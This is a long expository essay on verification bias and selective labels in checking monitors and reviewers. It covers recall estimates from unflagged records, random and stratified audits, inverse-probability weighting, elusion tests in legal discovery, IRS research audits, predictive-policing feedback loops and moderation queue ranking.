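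In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (2022), Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues applied the method to a prostate cancer study in which 403 men each had three screening tests. Doctors advised a biopsy if any test was positive. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, because separate software had spotted a lesion on his MRI scan. The method assumes that the other 220 men have significant cancer at the rate found in that group's biopsies, so it estimates that either all of them have it or none do, based on one man who wasn't typical. Day and colleagues note that the usual advice is to verify a random selection of the people who test negative.

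### One fault in a thousand records

Suppose the team in the running example follows that advice and checks 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged records at random, which doubles its reading. Those 99,000 records contain 20 faults. These are the likely results:

| Faults found in the 1,000 | Chance | Estimated missed faults | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 percent | 0 | 100 percent |
| 1 | 17 percent | 99 | 45 percent |
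| 2 | 2 percent | 198 | 29 percent |

The true recall is 80 percent, but no single exercise can produce an estimate close to that. Over many repetitions, the team's estimates of the missed faults would average 20, the correct number. But a team that does the exercise once will probably find no faults and conclude that the monitor misses none. Finding none does limit how many faults could remain, but only loosely.

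Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medical data. In their example with 500 patients, estimated recall is 77 percent if the biopsies after normal scans find 2 cancers, 87 percent if they find 1 and 100 percent if they find none. They also cite a real study of a cervical cancer test, with 435 participants, that reported a corrected recall of 100 percent. If one woman who tested negative had turned out to have the disease, the figure would have been 70 percent.

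To see how often this happens, they simulated a screening study with 5,000 people, 10 percent of whom were ill. They measured the test's accuracy as the chance that it scores a random ill person above a random healthy one, called the *AUC*. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The true AUC was 0.75. They then hid most of the diagnoses, keeping about 10 percent of them, mostly those of people with high scores, and applied the correction.

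Over 2,000 repetitions the corrected values averaged 0.758, so the method was nearly right on average. But 95 percent of them fell between 0.577 and 0.860, a range that runs from a nearly useless test to a good one. The study of 5,000 people was about as precise as one of 100 people who had all received a definitive diagnosis.

Verifying more people helps only if it finds more of the missed cases. When Cronin and Vickers kept 60 percent of the diagnoses but almost none for people with low scores, the estimates were about as scattered as before. The usual way of calculating a margin of error also failed. It resamples the study's data many times, and if the data contain no missed cases, the resamples won't contain any either.

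The correction also relies on the reviewers' verdicts. If they recognise only half the faults in each group, the estimated number of faults halves in both, and the recall estimate stays the same on average. But reviewers may look harder at flagged records. Pavlou and colleagues describe this as diagnostic review bias, in which a positive first test leads a doctor to examine the second more carefully. If reviewers recognised half of the flagged faults but only a quarter of the unflagged ones, even a check of all 99,000 unflagged records would find just 5 missed faults and give an estimated recall of 89 percent.

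Sometimes a team can wait for missed faults to appear instead of looking for them. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results, but only 57 had the definitive test. The other 74 showed no sign of a clot over the following year. According to Pavlou and colleagues, a normal result was right 96 percent of the time if those 74 are counted as healthy, and 91 percent of the time if they are left out. The Swedish breast-screening trial also relied on waiting when it counted interval cancers. Waiting works less well for many faults in other fields. A false invoice, for example, may never be discovered.

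### Selective labels

People who choose what to check create a similar gap in the data. *Selective labels* are outcomes known only for the cases that an earlier decision led someone to examine. Lakkaraju and colleagues described them in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that person. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with this problem, including financial auditing, child welfare and content moderation.

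If a monitor's score alone determines which records people check, the team can group records by score and apply the correction within each group, as long as it checks some records in every group. A person may instead choose a record because of a rumour or a nervous answer. If nobody wrote that reason down, the team can't group records by it.

Earlier in the running example, an auditor checked 100 unflagged records on a hunch and found 2 faults. From that result, the Begg and Greenes formula gives an estimate of 1,980 missed faults and a recall of about 4 percent. But because the hunch was good, the auditor picked records that were more likely to be faulty than the rest, so their fault rate is a poor estimate of the rate in the other 98,900.

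Unrecorded reasons can even reverse the apparent signs of a fault. Suppose people choose the 1,000 records, and that they open untidy records routinely but tidy ones only after a tip:

| | Untidy records | Tidy records |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Faults among them | 50 | 50 |
| Share that is faulty | 1 percent | 0.05 percent |
| Records that people open | 900, at random | 100, after tips |
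| Faults they find | 9 | 5 |
| Share of opened records that is faulty | 1 percent | 5 percent |

Across all records, untidy ones are 19 times as likely to be faulty as tidy ones, but among the opened records, tidiness appears to predict faults. A model trained on these results would send reviewers to tidy records. Weighting the results by appearance wouldn't help, because it would treat the 100 records opened because of tips as typical of all 95,000 tidy ones. If people had logged the tips, the team could have analysed those records separately.

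Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found such a reversal in heart patients. They trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The ECGs came from emergency patients whom doctors had chosen for catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. Among those patients, the models predicted fairly well who would get a stent or bypass (AUCs between 0.740 and 0.770). Among patients who'd had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the models did worse than guessing at predicting death or another major heart event within 30 days (AUCs between 0.381 and 0.478).

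Doctors sometimes order catheterisation despite a normal-looking ECG because of symptoms or blood tests that the model isn't given. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore go with serious disease. In the researchers' simulation, weighting patients by their ECG alone did not prevent the reversal, but weighting them by their true chance of being tested, which depended partly on the hidden information, restored a useful ranking.

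The comparison is imperfect because the models learned to predict one outcome and were evaluated on another in the untested group, but that probably doesn't explain the whole result. For the same untested patients and outcome, a model trained on a kind of heart attack that usually shows on an ECG reached an AUC of 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show on an ECG, reached only 0.310.

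### How far statistics can help

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a lender that wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. The lender knew whether borrowers had repaid the loans that officers approved and the model would have refused, but it had no repayment data for loans that officers refused and the model would have approved. It couldn't safely infer those missing outcomes from the approved loans, because the officers may have relied on impressions they never recorded.

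Without further assumptions, such data give only a range. Suppose an algorithm would choose 1,000 records, and people have already opened 300 of them and found 9 faults. The other 700 could all be clean or all be faulty, so the algorithm's choices contain between 9 and 709 faults. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers by assuming that the people choosing cases had no relevant information beyond what was recorded, and that every kind of case had some chance of being chosen.

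The second assumption can fail even if the first one holds. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often can't solve the problem even when the data contain everything the experts knew. If experts always skip a certain kind of record, the data contain no outcomes for it, so reweighting can't help. One of their proposals is to use the experts' consistent decisions in place of the missing outcomes. For an oversight team, that would mean treating records that every reviewer skips as clean. This is reasonable if the reviewers are right, but the model would also learn any blind spot they share.

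Differences between reviewers can help more. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which could be applied to oversight as follows. Two inspectors each receive 10,000 records at random. The first opens 1,000 and finds 30 faults, and the second opens 2,000 and finds 45. An algorithm then picks the 1,000 most suspicious of the 2,000 records the second inspector opened, so the result of every check is already known. If those 1,000 contain 38 faults, the algorithm has found more than the first inspector did with the same number of checks. But it chose only from records that a person had already thought worth opening, so this doesn't test how well it would choose from all 10,000. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) also uses differences between decision-makers, but finds that an exact correction needs assumptions that are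 "overly strong".

A randomised trial can compare two ways of choosing what to check, even when nobody knows how many faults there are. Suppose a team splits its records at random into two halves. People find 50 faults in the half where they choose what to check unaided, and 80 in the half where an algorithm advises them. Because the split was random, the halves contain about the same number of faults, so people missed about 30 fewer with advice. D'Amour attributes the general result to Ben-Michael and colleagues. That result holds only if a check has the same outcome however someone chose the record, which may not have been true in Senegal, where inspectors could put less effort into the algorithm's cases.

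### When confirmed flags train the next monitor

The gaps matter more if a team uses its results to decide where to look next. In 2018, Ensign and colleagues built a simple model of this for *predictive policing*, in which software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) review that study, among others, in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*.

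In the model, an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime in neighbourhood A or B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only patrol to the neighbourhood it stands for, and put the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, they add another ball for that neighbourhood.

Suppose the urn starts with 10 balls for each of two neighbourhoods, A and B, and a patrol has a 20 percent chance of discovering a crime in A and a 10 percent chance in B. A fair split would send two thirds of the patrols to A. But A gains balls faster, so it gets more patrols and then gains even more balls. Ignoring chance variation, by the time A has 1,000 balls, B has only 100, and A gets 91 percent of the patrols. In the long run, its share approaches 100 percent. Even if the crime rates were equal, starting with 6 balls for A and 4 for B would give A 60 percent of the patrols on average, no matter how long the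 police continued.

Crimes that residents report can weaken this loop, because they enter the records regardless of where the patrol goes. Suppose residents report a crime with a daily probability of 20 percent in A and 10 percent in B, and the police add balls for those reports too. A's share of patrols then settles at about 73 percent instead of approaching 100. It would settle at two thirds if the police used only the residents' reports, but the crimes that patrols discover still raise A's share.

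Even then, the result is fair only if people in both places report the same fraction of crimes. If B's residents reported half as often, A would get 80 percent of the patrols. In a simulation of Bogotá described by Semsar and colleagues, Akpinar and colleagues used victims' reports instead of arrests. Their models predicted fewer crime hot spots in districts where people reported less, regardless of how much crime there was.

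Crime reporting also depends on residents' relationship with the police. Residents report more if they consider the police legitimate, according to research cited in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025), and their past dealings with the police also affect reporting. Heavy or hostile patrols could therefore change how much crime residents report. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for areas whose reporting differs from that of similar areas, but cautions that this difference is not an estimate of missing crime.

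The loop can form without sophisticated software. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive policing with sending officers to areas with many past crimes. Both developed feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some simulations the bias led to over-policing of White neighbourhoods, unlike in earlier studies of other cities.

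There is less evidence from real patrols. A randomised trial in Los Angeles found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when analysts chose the hot spots and days when an algorithm did. But according to Semsar and colleagues, the trial didn't examine where patrols would concentrate after the algorithm had been used for a long time.

A monitor can enter a similar loop when its developers train the next version on reviewers' verdicts. In the running example, reviewers who recognise half the faults they read will confirm 40 and pass the other 40 as clean. If the developers also treat every unflagged record as clean, 60 of the 100 faults enter the training data labelled as clean, and the next monitor may learn to ignore similar faults.

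The team might not notice, because the verdicts on false alarms do help. Suppose the next version flags only 500 records, of which 75 are faulty. Precision has risen from 8 to 15 percent, but recall has fallen from 80 to 75 percent. The team can see the improvement in precision in the log of checked flags, where recall still appears to be 100 percent.

Developers should add complaints from customers or users to the training data, because complaints can reveal faults that the monitor missed. They help most if people complain about all kinds of faults at similar rates, but customers are less likely to complain about billing errors in their favour.

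Ensign and colleagues also proposed a change to the urn. When a patrol discovers a crime in A, the police add a ball only with a probability equal to B's current share of the balls, and they use A's share for crimes in B. Each discovery therefore counts for less in the neighbourhood that patrols visit more often, and in the example A's share settles at the correct two thirds. This works because both neighbourhoods always have some chance of a visit. Records below a monitor's threshold have no chance of being checked, so the monitor's developers can't correct for their absence by weighting the faults they find, and would have to check some unflagged records too.

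## Random samples and the division of a fixed review budget

A team can add a random audit to either arrangement by setting aside some of its reading time. Besides any deterrent effect, this gives every record a known chance of selection, which neither human choice nor a monitor's flags can provide. The team can then estimate how many faults remain in the records that nobody picked, which it needs to do to correct for verification bias. However, most random checks find nothing, and reviewers could have spent the time on more suspicious records. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below assume that reviewers recognise every fault they read.

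### Weighting faults by their chance of selection

When the team in the running example checks 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged records at random, each fault it finds counts as 99, because every record there has a 1 in 99 chance of selection. A fault in a flagged record counts once, because the team reads all 1,000 of those. In general, if πᵢ is the chance that the team reads record i:

estimated number of faults = sum of 1/πᵢ over all the faults found

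Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*. It gives the right total on average. For example, a fault with a 1 in 99 chance of selection adds 99 to the estimate when it is selected and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average.

The method also works when people choose what to check. In the earlier example, an auditor followed a hunch and found 2 faults among 100 unflagged records. Suppose the auditor also draws 1,000 of the other 98,900 unflagged records at random. Each fault in the random draw then counts as about 99, but the first 2 faults still count as 2, so it no longer matters what prompted the hunch.

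A haphazard sample can't be weighted in this way because nobody knows each record's chance of being picked. The team could give more weight to the long records if the reviewer picked 700 short ones for every 300 long ones, and this would fix the estimate if the reviewer had picked at random within each group. But the reviewer may also have avoided records with many tables, and the team can't correct for that without knowing about it.

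*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) separates what the checked cases establish alone from what random selection adds. If 1,000 unflagged records turn out clean, the other 98,000 could in principle all be faulty. But if the 1,000 were chosen at random, this is extremely unlikely, because the sample would almost certainly have contained some faulty records.

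### What a clean sample rules out

If n random checks find no faults, then with 95 percent confidence the true fault rate is below about 3/n. This *rule of three* holds because a fault rate of p produces n clean checks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n.

If 1,000 checks find no faults, the limit is 0.3 percent. Applied to 99,000 unflagged records, that allows up to 297 missed faults. The monitor caught 80, so its recall could be as low as 80 out of 377, or 21 percent. Its true recall is 80 percent, but a team that had doubled its reading and found nothing could not rule out that the monitor misses most faults.

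To show that recall is at least half, the team has to rule out more than 80 missed faults, which takes about 3,700 random checks that find no faults. If the unflagged records contain 20 faults, the chance of finding none in that many checks is only about 47 percent. If the team finds one, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and recall could be as low as 39 percent.

### Drawing more records from likelier places

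*Stratified sampling* can make better use of the same number of checks. The team divides the records into groups, or strata, and draws at random within each one. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed faults are among the 4,000 unflagged records with the highest scores, just below the monitor's threshold. Checking 1,000 of those 4,000 finds 3.75 faults on average, compared with 0.2 when the 1,000 are drawn from all 99,000 unflagged records.

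However, the best division for finding faults isn't the best one for estimating how many there are:

| Division of 1,000 checks | Missed faults found on average | Standard deviation of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Plain draw from all 99,000 | 0.2 | 44 |
| All from the top 4,000 | 3.75 | 7, but the estimate leaves out the other 5 faults |
| 800 from the top 4,000, 200 from the rest | 3.0 | 49 |
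| 250 from the top 4,000, 750 from the rest | 1.0 | 29 |

The standard deviation shows roughly how far an estimate tends to fall from its average, which is the true 20 in every row except the second. The 800–200 split finds many more faults than a plain draw but gives a slightly less precise estimate. Each fault found by the 200 checks counts as 475 in the estimate. The last division is close to the best possible for estimation, but its typical error is still larger than the number being estimated.

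A team doesn't know these fault rates in advance, so it has to guess them or estimate them from a small pilot sample. Choi and colleagues tested simpler rules on a language model's answers to exam questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks, dividing them in proportion to group size gave a typical error of 2.46 percentage points in the model's estimated accuracy. Giving every group the same number gave a typical error of 4.56 points, because it put too many checks on small groups. Stated confidence was often far too high, but this did not bias the estimate because the researchers used it only to form the groups.

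About a fifth of those answers were wrong, so the task was much easier than estimating faults that occur once in 5,000 records.

### Prevalence and recall on social media

Pinterest uses unequal chances of selection to estimate the *prevalence* of content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which the company has run daily for over a year. It defines prevalence as the share of a day's views that went to violating content, so a post with a million views counts for far more than one with ten.

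The chance of drawing a post is proportional to C × (s + ε), where C is its number of views, s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models and ε is a small number that keeps the chance above zero. A language model then labels each sampled post, with Y = 1 for a violation and Y = 0 otherwise. If p is a post's chance of selection in one draw, the estimate is:

prevalence = (sum of C × Y/p) / (sum of C/p), over the sampled posts

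Dividing by p corrects for the oversampling of risky posts. In three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high when the risk score was used as when posts were sampled by views alone.

A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the score in a simulation, the estimates stayed correct on average, but their margins of error grew by 63 percent. Relying too heavily on a good score also reduced precision. Raising it to the fourth power made the margins 2.9 times as wide, because a violation with a low score was then very unlikely to be selected but carried a very large weight if it was.

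Weighting doesn't correct wrong labels. If 0.1 percent of views go to violations and the language model wrongly marks 0.1 percent of clean posts, measured prevalence roughly doubles. Overlooking a tenth of the violations would lower it by only a tenth. If f is the share of clean posts marked as violations and r is the share of violations recognised, the company can correct the figure:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

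People check a random part of each day's sample, which lets Pinterest estimate f and r. These checks have to be very accurate, because a small mistake in f matters a great deal when violations are this rare.

Prevalence also helps measure recall because it estimates the violations that moderation missed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that regulators should read this as precision and recall. They built a simple keyword filter that classified nearly 95 percent of comments correctly but caught only 33 percent of the toxic ones. In the running example, a monitor that flags nothing classifies 99.9 percent of records correctly, while the one that catches 80 of the 100 faults classifies only 99.1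 percent correctly.

Estimating recall from a plain random sample can take tens of thousands of labels. Wei and colleagues calculate that if 1 in 1,000 posts is a violation, a platform needs about 96,000 labels to estimate that rate to within 20 percent of its value. By the same standard, the team in the running example would have to read about 82,000 of its 99,000 unflagged records.

The researchers propose stratified sampling instead of a simple random sample. A classifier sorts the visible posts into groups by risk, people label a pilot sample from each, and groups where the labels vary more get more of the remaining checks. In a test on six Reddit forums, the researchers estimated that this would take 15 to 42 percent fewer labels than a simple random sample. The saving is useful, but personal attacks made up between 1.5 and 7 percent of visible comments in those forums, so the test provides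 little evidence about much rarer violations.

### Discarded documents in lawsuits

Lawyers face a similar problem in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side hands over relevant documents. They often use *technology-assisted review*, in which software learns from lawyers' decisions and ranks the remaining documents. Documents that rank too low go into a discard pile that nobody reads.

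Lawyers can check that pile by drawing a random sample from it, a method called an elusion test. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines *elusion* as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. According to *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists, these tests are becoming more popular partly because estimating recall directly is so burdensome when relevant documents are rare.

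But low elusion doesn't guarantee high recall. In the running example, elusion is 0.02 percent. If the monitor had caught only 8 of the 100 faults, elusion would be only 0.09 percent.

Lawyers have often used samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* calls this "an odd fixation". A margin of 2 points is useless if the true elusion rate is 0.02 percent. In the running example, finding no faults in 2,399 checks would still allow, by the rule of three, about 124 missed faults and a recall of 39 percent.

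Some teams retrain the software whenever the sample contains a relevant document, then draw another sample, and stop once a sample contains none. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that this makes a lucky sample more likely to end the review. For the monitor that misses 92 faults, a random check of 1,000 unflagged records has a 39 percent chance of finding none of them. If retraining doesn't help, the chance that at least one of three such checks finds none is 78 percent.

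An elusion test also leaves out documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS therefore recommends sampling both the documents reviewers marked relevant and those they marked irrelevant, along with the discard pile. Suppose again that reviewers in the running example pass 40 of the 80 flagged faults. Counting only the 20 unflagged faults as missed would give a recall of 67 percent for the whole process, when it is really 40 percent. The 40 passed faults are fairly easy to find because they are among just 960 records. A careful second reader who rechecked 100 of those records would find about 4 of the faults.

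Lawyers may also use keywords to remove documents before the software ranks the rest. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors and commentators who want to validate only the software, and argues that recall should be measured across the entire search. A team that samples only the software's discards cannot find a relevant email that the keyword filter had already removed.

The opposing side has an interest in how this is done. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018), the parties agreed to try in good faith to settle disagreements over recall and validation, and to take any that remained to a special master, a court-appointed official.

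### Research audits and tax revenue

The IRS runs random audits alongside audits meant to recover money. Its National Research Program has audited about 15,000 returns a year, drawn at random within strata, though the number has been falling. Examiners go through these returns almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to build a score it uses to help choose ordinary audits. The random audits therefore also bring in revenue indirectly, but they burden many people who have done nothing wrong.

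Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, developed Adaptive Bin Sampling to find unpaid tax and estimate its total across all returns using the same audits. A model predicts how much unpaid tax auditing each return would find, and the method groups returns with similar predictions into bins. It then repeatedly draws a bin, favouring those with higher predictions, and picks a return at random from it. A setting controls how strongly it favours high predictions. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the IRS can weight the results to estimate the total.

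The researchers tested this on research audits from 2006 to 2014, treating the audited returns as if they were all the returns in the country. Each method could choose 600 a year:

| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias in the estimated average | Standard deviation of that estimate | Audits that changed little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5 percent | 14.7 percent | 53.1 percent |
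| Highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4 percent | 8.8 percent | 36.5 percent |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1 percent | 7.5 percent | 38.3 percent |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6 percent | 24.5 percent | 38.3 percent |

Audits chosen by Adaptive Bin Sampling found 93 percent as much unpaid tax as audits of only the highest predictions, and the method's estimates had almost no bias. But those estimates varied much more, so their typical error, including both bias and random variation, was about 25 percent, compared with 19 percent for the highest predictions alone and 10 percent for the version with some random audits.

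Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates that aren't guaranteed to be unbiased unacceptable for many public purposes. I think this is reasonable for a figure that informs policy over many years. Random errors tend to cancel out over that time, and the IRS can calculate their likely size. A bias may persist, and outside a test like this one nobody knows how large it is. For a single year's estimate, though, the simple mixture looks better.

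The IRS has also tried using AI to choose research audits. According to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*, the agency selected 4,000 returns with AI and 4,000 by its usual method in a pilot that began with the 2019 filing season. The GAO later found that the IRS had not fully documented the variables in its selection models or who was responsible for each step. The agency has since begun to fix this. Such records matter especially for research audits because analysts need to know how the returns were chosen to weight the results correctly.

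For ordinary audits, the IRS has little evidence on whether its newer AI models select cases better than the methods they replaced. TIGTA, the Treasury's tax watchdog, found in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) that the agency had tested models before introducing them but lacked sufficient processes to evaluate them afterwards. A pilot suggested that one model for individual returns would yield more tax per hour of audit work but also more audits that left the return unchanged. The IRS had not decided whether to use it.

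TIGTA recommended using audit results to refine the models, including results on issues that examiners had added themselves. The IRS agreed, subject to staffing. This should help, but the IRS can't learn from ordinary audits what the models miss in returns that nobody selects, so it would still need random audits.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports officials' concern that with fewer enforcement staff, the IRS will complete fewer audits and may not have enough results to train new models or retrain old ones. Retraining matters most when a new tax law changes how people fill in their returns. In most of the IRS's AI tools for tax compliance and fraud, the model scores or recommends cases and an official decides whether to pursue them. Worse models would therefore give those officials worse cases to choose from.

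### Adjusting audits as errors appear

With the methods so far, reviewers fix the number of checks and then ask how many faults got through. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) instead presents an algorithm that limits the share of an AI system's errors that escape review and is designed to use as few audits as possible.

Each AI decision comes with a confidence score. The simplest version of the algorithm sends every decision below a threshold to an auditor and spot-checks the others with a small probability γ. Let α be the share of errors allowed to escape, and let π be the chance that a decision had of an audit, which is 1 below the threshold and γ above it. When an audit finds an error, the algorithm changes the threshold by:

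η × (1 − π − α) / π

Here η controls the size of the steps. An audit that finds no error leaves the threshold where it is.

Suppose α is 10 percent, γ is 5 percent and η is 0.01. An error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.001, so slightly fewer decisions get a full audit. An error found in a spot check raises it by 0.17, a much larger step because spot checks catch only one in 20 errors above the threshold. The threshold stays level overall if there are 170 errors below it for every 20 above it. Spot checks catch one of those 20, so 19 of the 190 errors are missed, which is the intended 10 percent.

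Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of escaped errors differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where n is the expected number of errors. This holds even if the confidence scores are poor or the AI system changes over time. With the settings above, the bound is 1 percentage point for 12,000 errors. For the 100 faults in the running example, it is 120 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. Making η a hundred times larger would reduce that to 21 points, but then a single error found in a spot check would raise the threshold so far that the team would have to audit everything afterward.

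The researchers also offer a version for rare errors that limits escaped errors as a share of all decisions. With the original settings and 100,000 records, its guarantee allows that share to exceed the chosen limit by up to 0.12 percentage points. In the running example, 0.1 percent of the records are faulty, so a team could meet the guarantee without auditing anything.

The guarantee also assumes that auditors never miss an error. If they recognise only half of the errors they see, the algorithm adjusts only to those. With a target miss rate of 10 percent, auditors would catch 90 percent of the errors they can recognise, which is 45 percent of all errors. The other 55 percent would get through while the algorithm appeared to be on target.

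### Longer documents and the same number of checks

Reviewers sometimes need to judge whether a single long document is reliable. An AI-written report might contain dozens of claims, and one false claim could be enough to mislead its readers. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) examines what a reviewer can conclude after checking a few claims at random and finding nothing wrong.

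Suppose a document has n claims, f of them false, and the reviewer checks b. The chance that it passes is:

q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. If p is the reviewer's initial belief that the document is reliable, the chance that it is reliable after passing is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

These are the results when p is 50 percent and an unreliable document has 2 false claims:

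| | 10 claims | 80 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an unreliable document passes 5 checks | 22 percent | 88 percent |
| Chance that a document that passed is reliable | 82 percent | 53 percent |
| Checks needed to raise that chance to 80 percent | 5 | 40 |
| Checks needed to raise it to 90 percent | 7 | 53 |

After 5 clean checks of the longer document, the reviewer knows hardly more than before. An opinion poll of 1,000 people works about as well in a large country as in a small one because it estimates a share of the population, whereas this reviewer wants to rule out even 2 false claims. The problem is much smaller if the number of false claims grows with the document's length. If a fifth of the claims in unreliable documents are false, 5 clean checks of an 80-claim document still give a 76 percent chance that it is reliable.

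Bańka and Chudziak suggest checking more claims when a document contains more, or limiting the length of AI-generated documents. A shorter document helps only if the AI leaves out false claims along with true ones, or if the reviewer can check a larger share of what remains. Their calculations also assume that the reviewer recognises every false claim they check. If the reviewer recognised only half of them, a 10-claim document that passed would have a 64 percent chance of being reliable instead of 82 percent.

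## Content moderation: user reports, classifier flags and human queues

Large social media platforms use both arrangements. Users choose posts to report, classifiers (monitors trained to recognise particular violations) flag others, and moderators receive both. Suppose a teenager posts a photo of a classmate with a cruel nickname in the caption. Everyone at their school understands the nickname, but a stranger would see an ordinary photo.

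### Reports, trusted flaggers and classifiers

The classmate can report the photo and knows exactly what is wrong with it, but the platform decides how much effort a report takes. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (October 2025) announced a provisional finding that Facebook and Instagram lacked simple ways to report illegal content. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission's objections included unnecessary steps and "dark patterns", designs that may confuse or discourage users. Stanciuc's *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (2026) says the Commission counted 11 to 20 clicks per report. Meta denied breaking the rules, but in November 2026 it made a binding commitment to cut this to two clicks within four months. A long form probably also affects which posts get reported,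 because people who are upset or in a hurry may give up first.

A child-protection charity could report the photo instead. Under the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a national regulator can make such an organisation a "trusted flagger". Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, says on its *Trusted flaggers* page that an applicant must have expertise in finding illegal content, be independent of the platforms, and submit notices diligently, accurately and objectively. Public bodies and non-governmental organisations can apply, but individuals can't, according to EDRi's *Trusted Flaggers guide for designation* (2023).

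Platforms must give priority to notices that a trusted flagger submits within its area of expertise, and must decide on them without undue delay. The regulator chooses who gets priority and the flagger chooses what to report, but the platform decides whether the post breaks the law. The priority covers only content that the flagger considers illegal, which may exclude a cruel nickname that breaks a platform's rules but no law.

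Many platforms already had voluntary schemes of this kind. Radel-Cormann (2026) reports in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* that a study for the Commission found 47 schemes, 31 of them run by platforms. Organisers often chose the flaggers by reputation. The most common subjects were intellectual property, the protection of minors and online violence, including violence against women. Giving some problems priority can make others wait longer, especially those that no organisation specialises in. In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on awarding, suspending and revoking official trusted flagger status.

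A classifier can score every post in scope, even if no one has complained about it. Its developers choose the training examples and the score at which a post is flagged. The classifier would probably give the teenager's photo a low score, so the classmate's report is very important.

### How Facebook's simulator ranked the queue

Reports still compete for moderators' time. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to test changes to its review queues before making them. Each user report or classifier flag creates a "job", so two reports of the same photo create two jobs. The system sorts jobs into queues by features such as language, region and suspected violation.

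One way to rank them is by "review value", the bad experiences that a review would prevent relative to the effort it takes. A simple version could multiply the chance of a violation by its severity and the expected further views, then divide by the review time. Here are two invented posts:

| | Offensive joke spreading fast | Threat in a small group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation | 10 percent | 50 percent |
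| Severity | 1 | 10 |
| Expected further views | 100,000 | 400 |
| Review time | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Review value | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The joke ranks far ahead of the threat, which would need a severity score above 100 to overtake it. Whoever sets the severity scale therefore decides which one a moderator sees first. The classmate's report would also rank low because only a few hundred pupils are likely to see the photo, even though being seen by those pupils hurts the classmate most.

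Waiting time can raise a job's priority. For reports that needed a quick answer, Makhijani and colleagues tested this formula:

priority = p + α × commit(t)

Here p is the predicted chance that the job will need escalation, and commit(t) grows with t, the time the job has waited. If commit(t) is the number of hours waited and α is 0.01, a job with p = 0.05 that has waited 30 hours scores 0.35, which puts it ahead of a new job with p = 0.3. In the simulation, fewer jobs missed their deadline with a larger α, but jobs that needed escalation waited longer.

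Managers can favour certain subjects too. For fast-spreading posts, the researchers multiplied predicted views by the largest of 1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂ and w₃p₃. The p's are the chances that a post is about civic matters, health or COVID, and the w's are weights that managers choose. With a weight of 4, a post with a 50 percent chance of being about civic matters counts double. At that weight, coverage of the three subjects rose by at least half of the possible gain, while overall coverage fell only modestly.

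Ranking whole queues raises a similar problem, because moderators may never reach a low-ranked queue if a higher one always has work. Giving each queue a fixed share of moderators' time prevents this. Staffing also affects waiting times. In one simulated example, moving a queue to another office raised the share of time reviewers were busy from 96.4 to 99.6 percent, and the average wait from about 3 minutes to 22.

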